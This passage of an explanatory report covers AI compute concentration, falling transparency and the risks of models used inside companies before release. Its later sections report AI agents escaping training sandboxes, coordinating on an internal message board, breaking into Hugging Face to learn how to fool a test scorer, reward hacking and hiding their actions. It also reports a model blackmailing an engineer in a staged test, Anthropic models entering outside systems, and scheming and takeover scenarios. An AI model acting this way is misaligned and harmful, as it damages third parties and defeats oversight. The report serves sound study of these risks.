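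The commission's staff saw several ways these deals could harm competition. A developer that has fitted its software to one company's chips and signed a long contract may find it slow and expensive to leave. Other start-ups may struggle to get chips because the partners have already reserved them. The cloud company, which also builds its own models, may learn things about its partner's models and finances that other competitors can't see. In their report, the staff did not decide whether any of the deals broke the law.

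Since then the developers have loosened some of these ties. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The following week OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Later in November Anthropic, until then closest to Amazon and Google, agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. A developer with three suppliers can bargain, and no single supplier can easily shut it down. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and all three develop their own models. Marciniak warns that a market can offer many products that all depend on the same few providers, and these contracts fit that description well.

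The owners of this computing power are still adding to it. In early 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure, and Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, after the first quarter of 2026 Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $725 billion in capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but the total would pay for about 1,000 runs like the $700 million one, or 1,200 supercomputers like El Capitan.

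### Cheaper methods

Several forces work against this concentration, and better algorithms are probably the most important. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that cost $700 million would cost less than $90 million two years later, even if chip prices didn't fall.

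The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in December 2024. It said that the final training run of its V3 model, which performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests, had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That sum left out the cost of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek had said, its earlier research and experiments, though many readers took it as the price of a leading model. The run still shows that a skilled team could train a very good model with less than a hundredth of the chip-hours in the Grok 4 example.

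Developing new ideas can cost even less. A university could have paid for the experiment in Google's paper introducing the transformer. It used about 1/900 as much compute as one of the company's earlier translation systems, according to OpenAI's 2018 analysis.

But the leaders can use better algorithms too. Over two years, the cost of matching an old result falls to an eighth, while the largest training runs grow about 25-fold at Epoch AI's rate. A follower can reach last year's level for much less money, but the leader applies the same methods to far more chips. Cheaper methods therefore let more organisations have good models, but don't necessarily bring more of them to the frontier.

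The largest training runs do not always get larger. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of its GPT models, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that spending on extra compute for post-training gave better returns at that point. Frequent pauses like this would give trailing developers time to catch up, but Epoch AI expected this one to be brief.

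### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A lag this short hardly matters to most users, and it limits what a leading company can charge.

This measure compares only models that the public can use, not the stronger ones that developers keep for themselves, so the distance to the real frontier is greater than three months, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Large open models also need a lot of memory to run. Some have about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a laboratory needs at least 13 of them just to load the model.

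Open weights have nevertheless let academics study models they could never have trained. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and by Besiroglu and colleagues' count, the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Companies benefit too, because outsiders find faults and make improvements for free, and new recruits already know the company's tools. But a company that no longer benefits can stop releasing models. And although open weights let many people use a strong model, they don't give them the ability to make one.

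### Public computers

Governments could supply the missing chips. In the United States, an official task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in January 2023 and estimated it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is less than half of 1% of what the four large companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. A pilot opened in January 2024, using existing government machines and donations from companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, so academics who want independence from the industry still rely on it for part of their computing.

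European governments have bought machines of their own. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025, at a cost of £225 million, and that September Germany opened JUPITER, which it had paid for together with the European Union. Both use Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100. The same run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations gives an idea of their size:

| Computer | AI chips | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
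| University department | 64 | 620 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 7 years |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 20 months |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 72 days |

These times hold only if the whole machine does nothing else. In practice, hundreds of research groups share a public computer, including climate scientists and chemists.

A public machine works well for training a model some way behind the frontier. Swiss institutions trained the open model Apertus on a national supercomputer with more than 10,000 chips. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

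China has gone further in this direction. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations built a notable fraction of the large models developed outside industry. They attribute this to state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receive more money and compute than their counterparts elsewhere. Concentration in private companies is therefore partly a political choice. A government could pay for a public laboratory at the frontier, but it would have to buy chips on the scale of Colossus, hire engineers to run them, and repeat this on a larger scale a year or two later.

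## How companies came to publish less

In the mid-2010s, most corporate AI laboratories published their research, including the methods behind their best results. Ten years later, frontier developers still publish papers, but they rarely explain how they built their leading models. They now also publish long reports on the dangers they tested for, which no company did in 2015.

### Publishing to attract researchers

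University researchers build their careers on papers, so companies that wanted to hire them had to let them keep publishing. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) reviews research showing that large technology companies set up laboratories resembling academic ones and took part in more and more scientific conferences. Some of that research suggests that the companies also wanted to stay close to universities to keep up with new methods.

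Even when companies published more, they kept some things back. In 2016, DeepMind explained in *Nature* how its Go-playing program AlphaGo worked, but it never released the program. Google's researchers trained networks on a collection of 300 million images that outsiders could not download.

Apple, the main exception, generally did not let its AI researchers publish, and many people in the field thought this made hiring harder. In October 2016 it recruited Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former student of Hinton's, to lead its AI research. That December he announced at the NeurIPS conference that Apple's researchers could now publish, and their first paper appeared within weeks.

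Companies were still publishing a lot in 2022. DeepMind produced 12% of that year's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and Google, according to figures Sifted reported.

### OpenAI's early emails

When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, some of them agreed privately that this policy would not last.

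The discussion began when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, emailed Musk on 2 January 2016 to warn that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. He linked to an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever summarised its argument for Musk, which was that if AI improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

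Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". *Steve Jobs and hiring* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the whole thread from the court records of Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

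OpenAI had already quoted the exchange in March 2024, soon after Musk sued. In his complaint, Musk called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) answered that Musk had known the science might stay private, but in the main text of its post it cut Sutskever's sentence off just before the words about recruitment. Those words show that OpenAI's openness was partly a way of hiring people, and that Sutskever expected it to end. A short email is weak evidence of a settled plan, but OpenAI also predicted in its public charter of April 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

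### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any topic. OpenAI published a paper on the model's design but held back the full model, the training data and the training code, saying people might use them to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it.

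Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. In August two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their copy shows that a company cannot keep a model to itself for long if it publishes the method and the training is cheap. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That does not settle whether the delay was necessary, since it may have prevented some misuse.

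Companies still release models in stages. Google, for example, says it may test a model internally, then give trusted outside testers access, and then open it to a small part of the public.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the broad mix of its training data, but customers could use the model only through OpenAI's own interface. The technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out even those details, along with the hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report did include test scores, and it showed that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. Readers could see from these results that OpenAI's methods worked, but the report didn't give enough detail to repeat them.

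That month, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important of the two reasons, though he expected safety to become more important later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

In 2019 OpenAI published how it had built GPT-2, though it withheld the full version. In 2023 it sold public access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built the model. Google made a similar change within two months. In 2022 it had published the size of its PaLM model, the amount of training data and the number of chips, but in May 2023 it withheld the size of PaLM 2. By late 2025 neither company disclosed the size of its flagship model.

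### Google DeepMind's delays

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) repeats the main points. Researchers found it harder to publish work that might reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research.

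If openness attracts researchers, these rules should have made hiring harder. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the figure was about two. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

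The rules are unlikely to be the main reason people left DeepMind. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and both companies disclose very little about how they train their leading models. Current and former staff also told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some disliked the move from open-ended research to work on Google's Gemini models. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left. Secrecy about training methods therefore seems to hurt hiring much less than it did at Apple in 2015.

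### Telling the motives apart

Companies have four main reasons to withhold information. Each leads to a somewhat different pattern of secrecy:

| Motive | What the company would withhold | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Anything that would help a rival | It publishes once rivals have caught up |
| Fear of misuse | Dangerous abilities, and the means to reproduce them | It goes on withholding after the commercial value has gone |
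| Security | Details that would help someone steal or sabotage a model | It shows the details to vetted experts and publishes a general description |
| Legal exposure | Data sources and test results that could help someone sue | It publishes after a case ends or a law protects it |

DeepMind's six-month embargo looks mostly commercial. A delay that long can protect a lead over competitors, but a paper that could help someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous afterward. Restrictions on papers about product weaknesses could also come from a fear of lawsuits.

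OpenAI's motive for withholding GPT-4's design is harder to judge. If the company had mainly feared misuse by customers, it would have had more reason to restrict access to the model than to keep its design secret. But Sutskever worried in 2016 that somebody else would build an unsafe system, and keeping the design secret does help against that. His 2023 interview is better evidence of the motive than what OpenAI chose to keep secret, because he ranked the motives himself and put competition, the less flattering one, ahead of safety.

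Companies also gave reasons for withholding information when researchers asked them to fill in a form for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same statement, that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific. It said that publishing its training compute could reveal its approach to competitors and help bad actors reverse-engineer its models, and that details about training data could help people poison the data by planting harmful examples in it.

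Security is a good reason to keep some details secret, but not to withhold all information about a subject. Both companies described their protections against model theft in enough detail to satisfy Wan and colleagues, who think that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security.

Fear of lawsuits probably explains some of the secrecy about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, and other developers face similar claims. But it does not explain why only IBM, of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied, names the sources of its licensed data, since a company that has paid for its data has less to fear from a copyright suit. Contracts may forbid disclosure, but a company could generally still earn the point for this disclosure by saying so. A commercial motive seems more likely, though some companies may not have bothered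 to name their sources.

### Measuring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to measure systematically how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions. Each company gets one point for each of 100 questions it answers well enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions were about the resources behind a company's flagship model, such as data and compute, 30 were about the model and its release, and 36 were about how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

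Two researchers score every answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond with corrections or new information, and these responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Lowest and highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 and 54 | Researchers' own search |
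| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 and 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 and 95 | Seven reports by companies, six by researchers |

The scores also became more uneven. The standard deviation was 14 points in 2024, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, and the published scores for 2025 give about 24. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to other businesses, scored 95, 72 and 66. The frontier developers did much worse:

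| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | – | – | 14 |

The average changed partly because of how the researchers collected and scored the information. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and companies revealed new information on 16.6 questions on average. In 2025 only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to write one, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers had to prepare averaged 25. The researchers also replaced 55 of the 100 questions, changed another 36 and made several of them stricter.

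Some companies did become less open, though, and their cases are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point fall in the average. OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its training data. Meta published a detailed technical report on Llama 2 but none on its later flagship, Llama 4 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025).

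Wan and colleagues argue that the wide range of scores shows that companies largely choose how much to disclose. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, so a company can answer every question in that category if it wants to. But IBM estimates that it spent about $10 million on its model, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs, so its methods are probably worth less to a rival than OpenAI's or Google's.

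The index measures whether a company discloses information, not whether the information is true or the company's practices are good. A company with weak security can earn a point by describing it, and IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its model is safe. A company earns as much for publishing a list of changes to a model as for publishing the training compute. The index covers only one released model from each company, so it shows almost nothing about what a developer is using internally. It also gives little credit for information that a company shares privately with a government or an outside evaluator.

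### What outsiders still cannot learn

Outsiders usually cannot find out what data a company used to train a model. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index earned no points for disclosing basic properties of their data, such as its size and languages. None of them adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can inflate a model's scores.

Most companies also keep their training compute secret. Only IBM and Writer disclosed it in 2025, and the developers thought to use the most compute were among the most secretive. Outsiders therefore have to rely on estimates, such as Epoch AI's, or on documents for investors, such as Anthropic's share-sale filing.

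Unreleased models are even harder to learn about, because a developer may never publish a system card for a model it uses only internally.

Companies usually keep a model's raw reasoning private too. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. One reason it gave was competitive advantage, since rivals could train their own models on the full text. It also wanted to leave the reasoning unpolished so that its staff could monitor it for signs of manipulation, and did not want users to see it in that form. DeepSeek showed users the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI still treats raw reasoning as sensitive, and lets Transluce's assessors read it only under the restrictions of their pilot.

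Failed tests are the hardest to find out about, because outsiders seldom know which tests a company ran. A developer can test several checkpoints, improve the model and report only the final results. It can also drop a test that produced awkward or confusing results. Medical researchers partly address this problem by registering a trial before it starts, so that others can notice if the results never appear. AI developers have no comparable public register.

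### What companies now publish about safety

Companies can fairly reply that they publish safety information that did not exist in 2015, when few people tested models for dangerous abilities and the models could do much less harm. For example, OpenAI released a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4. It describes how more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and gives examples of harmful answers from an early version of the model.

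System cards have since become longer and more detailed. They typically report how often a model refuses harmful requests, how easily users can trick it, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and how it behaves when it works on its own. Many also describe what the developer did to reduce these risks.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, runs to about 120 pages and includes two findings that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. In one staged test, the model was given information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it usually tried to blackmail him. Anthropic also disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early checkpoint and advised against releasing it.

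A skilled reader of a 2015 research paper could often repeat the work and find mistakes, but a reader of a system card mostly has to trust the company, because the tests and the model's training are private. Only IBM published enough code and instructions in 2025 for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Just four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release: IBM, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI.

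Companies also decide when, and sometimes whether, to publish a system card. Google released its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier.

Risk reports could fill part of this gap. In these reports, a developer periodically assesses the dangers from its models, including those it uses only internally, so a report does not have to wait for a release. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on the danger that its models might sabotage the company's work or other people's. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the reasoning. The developer still writes the report and can redact information before publication.

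## What happens inside a company before release

A leading model can spend months inside a company before the public can use it. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared.

In the months before a model's release, its developer trains it, tests its checkpoints, lets staff and automated research agents work with it, and decides whether to release it. Many developers' safety policies have concentrated on testing before release. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still in the laboratory. It said that pre-release testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

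METR warned that before a model is released, thieves could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody gave it, during training or internal use. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent most of this. METR added that a company can end the risks of internal use by no longer using the model, but thieves can steal a trained model as long as a copy exists. It still thought tests before release were necessary, but it also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous ones before many staff use it, protect the weights, monitor internal use, and publish the policies they follow.

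### Training

In one common form of post-training, the model works as an agent. It gets a task and a computer, takes many steps on its own, such as running programs and opening files, and receives a reward if the result is right. The computer is a sandbox, meaning that developers isolate it and it should be able to reach other systems only when the task requires it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents got past these limits during training in May 2026. On 8 May, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried, unsuccessfully, to get online. Four days later, another agent left a note on a shared internal service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an unintended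 message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

Rewards can make such behaviour more common. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward, so the training reinforced this behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face break-in and found that complex cheating had become more frequent as training went on.

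At this stage, the researchers who set the tasks and the engineers who run the sandboxes make most of the decisions. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to security incidents still did not understand the significance of the messages. An outsider would have seen almost nothing, and OpenAI first described the May events publicly in August.

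### Tests on checkpoints

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it could do. If a model refuses to attack a computer, they can't measure its hacking skills, and a thief who removed the refusals could do far more with it than the test showed. But testers are then running a capable model with fewer restraints than the public version has.

OpenAI was running such a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and use weaknesses in software. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

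The company had warnings before the break-in. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the internal service they were using as a message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The service failed on 4 July under the load from the agents. Responders discovered the takeover on 5 July and shut the service down. The company made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

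Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained a limited amount of internal data. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

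In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning expressed concern that the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer in OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the answer, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

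Very hard tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks (198 of 898), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had far more computing time than OpenAI's customers can buy, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Test designers could reduce this danger by giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

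OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The automatic reviewer that checks agents' actions in its products would also have flagged many of the dangerous steps. This is evidence that the internal version was much less safe than the public one. Some of the difference was deliberate, since the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. But a reviewer that only alerts staff would not have lowered the agents' scores, so OpenAI could have removed the refusals and kept the reviewer.

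Having many checkpoints also makes a dangerous model harder to withdraw. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July the company shut down a checkpoint from that family that it had missed. Earlier, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had used material left behind by the first agents to regain control of parts of OpenAI's network. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but had different post-training.

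Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems but not who had sent it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

### Use by staff and research agents

Staff often start using a model while others are still testing it. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment broadly enough to cover a small program that staff use to sort email, but they are concerned with highly advanced models that can do many kinds of work.

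Stix and colleagues write that a model used only inside a company may have weaker safeguards than a public one. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. A company also has less commercial reason to make an internal tool reliable than a public product. The internal model may also be able to change the company's code or run programs without a person's approval. Stix and colleagues had little public information about what companies allowed, so much of their paper describes what could happen.

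One of their two main scenarios is loss of control. A company automates its AI research with a model that is secretly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, which researchers call scheming. The model does useful work, so staff give it harder projects, more chips and wider access. Reviews and restrictions get in its way, and it learns to avoid them without attracting attention. It may weaken monitoring or sabotage research that could expose it. By the time people notice, copies of it are working throughout the company and staff may no longer be able to stop them.

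Faster research would leave less time to notice. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They assume that it normally triples each year, and that an AI system then "triples the rate of progress", so that it grows ninefold:

- Normal progress after *t* years: E₀ × 3ᵗ
- Progress with the AI system: E₀ × 9ᵗ
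- Time to make a normal year's progress: 9ᵗ = 3, so *t* = ½ year

This example actually describes research that goes twice as fast, because two normal years of threefold growth produce ninefold growth. If research went three times as fast, a normal year's progress would take four months, and efficiency would grow 27-fold in a year. The example also assumes that nothing else slows the work down. Researchers with three times as many ideas still need chips to test them, and an AI system that writes code faster does not make a long training run finish sooner.

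The Hugging Face break-in partly matches the scenario. The agents exceeded their permissions, cooperated without approval and tried to alter records of what they had done. But they were only pursuing a better test score. OpenAI also found that they openly described their attempts at deception in their chains of thought, so staff reading these at the time could have caught them. The scenario becomes much more dangerous if future models also keep their aims out of their reasoning, or if nobody reads it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a more direct test of the danger, in which someone spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a hostile model might start running without permission.

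In the other main scenario, people misuse the power that a model gives them. A company's AI systems improve one another so quickly that the company gains a huge economic or military advantage. Outsiders might not notice, because better software may not require new data centres. An executive and a few trusted researchers could then use the system to influence politics or even seize control of a government. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, but here AI systems could do much of the work. The break-in isn't evidence for this scenario, because nobody at OpenAI directed it.

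Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for scheming before staff use it and limit each person's access to what their work requires. They want a board to decide on internal use and a separate team to monitor it. Companies would also give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal use begins and prepare emergency plans with governments.

These measures would have helped only partly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing, before a board would normally approve a model for staff use. METR and Stix and colleagues recommend testing earlier, but that also requires safer places to test. A monitoring team with the power to stop a run might have acted on the alert of 27 June, but only if it had recognised the danger that the staff on call missed. Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to the companies,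 so the companies would still be supervising themselves.

A reasonable objection to concern about internal use is that a company's own users are few, trained and watched. If one person in a million would use a model to do serious harm, a product with 100 million customers would have about 100 such users, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none. Employees also sign contracts, and the company knows who they are and can read what they ask the model to do.

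This argument works well for misuse by strangers, but much less well for the other risks. At OpenAI, the users that caused the trouble were about 700 AI agents, which staff training and employment contracts do not cover, and the people watching them missed the break-in for a week. Having few users also makes the second scenario worse, because a small group with sole access to a powerful model has fewer colleagues who might object. Stix and colleagues recognise in their own advice that restricting access reduces both the chance of misuse and the number of people who can hold the users to account.

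Outsiders learn very little about what happens inside a company before it releases a model. Stix and colleagues could not find out whether companies give their staff access to new models gradually, as they often do with the public.

### The decision to release

A developer's leaders decide whether to release a model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and an official responsible for the company's safety policy made that decision. Outside evaluators could advise both companies but had no vote.

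Leaders may release a model too early because a rival is about to release one. They may also have reasons not to release it at all. Stix and colleagues point out that selling access to a model lets competitors use it, and that a system that can do the work of scarce AI researchers could be worth more to its developer than the income from selling access.

Delaying a release out of caution can also put a company's abilities further ahead of what the public has seen, if staff keep using the unreleased model to build its successor. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. Such a delay still protects against misuse by customers, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the company does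 with the model in the meantime.

When a company releases a model, outsiders can usually read a system card and try the model themselves. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the Hugging Face break-in, so outsiders would have had no system card and no access to the model, and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

### How quickly companies noticed

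OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had entered the real systems of three organisations without authorisation during hacking tests. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and carried on.

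The known dates, all in 2026, allow a comparison:

| Case | Date of the event | Company noticed | Told those affected | Public knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal service | From 26 June | 27 June (suspicious activity), 5 July (takeover) | 6 July (the software's maker) | August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 16 July (break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
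| OpenAI agents use accounts on four other services | July | 20–28 July | Under way by 28 July | 28 July | OpenAI, while investigating the break-in |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |

Both companies were much slower to notice an intrusion than to report it. OpenAI took a week from the end of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to find its earliest case. It suspended all its hacking tests on the first day of its review, told the affected organisations within three days of finding the last case, and published its account three days after that.

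Neither company discovered its intrusions by monitoring the tests as they happened. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation concerned later activity in its own network. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that during that investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. Anthropic had the evidence in its files for months but looked for it only after a competitor's public admission.

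Victims cannot be relied on to detect intrusions themselves. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Without Anthropic's review, those two cases might never have become known.

*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the three cases by going through more than 141,000 test runs. If each case was a single run, that is about one run in 47,000. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Companies therefore need software to check every run and people to investigate what it flags.

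The dates come mostly from the companies and depend on what counts as noticing. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and the table would look worse for the company if its first row started in May. The first public statement, on 21 July, mentioned neither warning. OpenAI described both in its August report and acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR and Redwood could not check OpenAI's account of the warnings because the company had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

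The table also omits intrusions that nobody has detected and any that a company detected but did not disclose. The true delays could be longer, since the intrusions that are hardest to notice are the least likely to appear. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents, far more than the table contains. The table cannot show which developer is safest. A company with no known intrusions may have better sandboxes, or it may not have searched its records. Only the number of runs it has checked would help an outsider tell the difference.

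## A model of competition: how the number of rivals and what they know affect safety

Extra months of testing can make a developer's AI system safer, but they also give rivals time to overtake the developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off in a race to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, additional rivals usually make a disaster more likely and, more surprisingly, so does information about how capable the teams are. Later researchers relaxed several of the assumptions and found that the result about information is much less general than the result about rivals.

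### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *m*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

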